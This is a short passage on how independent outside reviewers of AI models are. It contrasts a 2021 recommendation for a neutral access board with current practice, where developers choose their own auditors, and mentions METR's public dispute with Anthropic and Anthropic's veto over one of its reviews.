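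Reviewers' independence depends more on institutions than on research. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a new model, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Five years later, developers still largely choose their own reviewers. METR was able to dispute Anthropic's conclusions in public, which the booster engineers did not manage to do before the Challenger launch, but Anthropic held a veto over at least one of METR's reviews.
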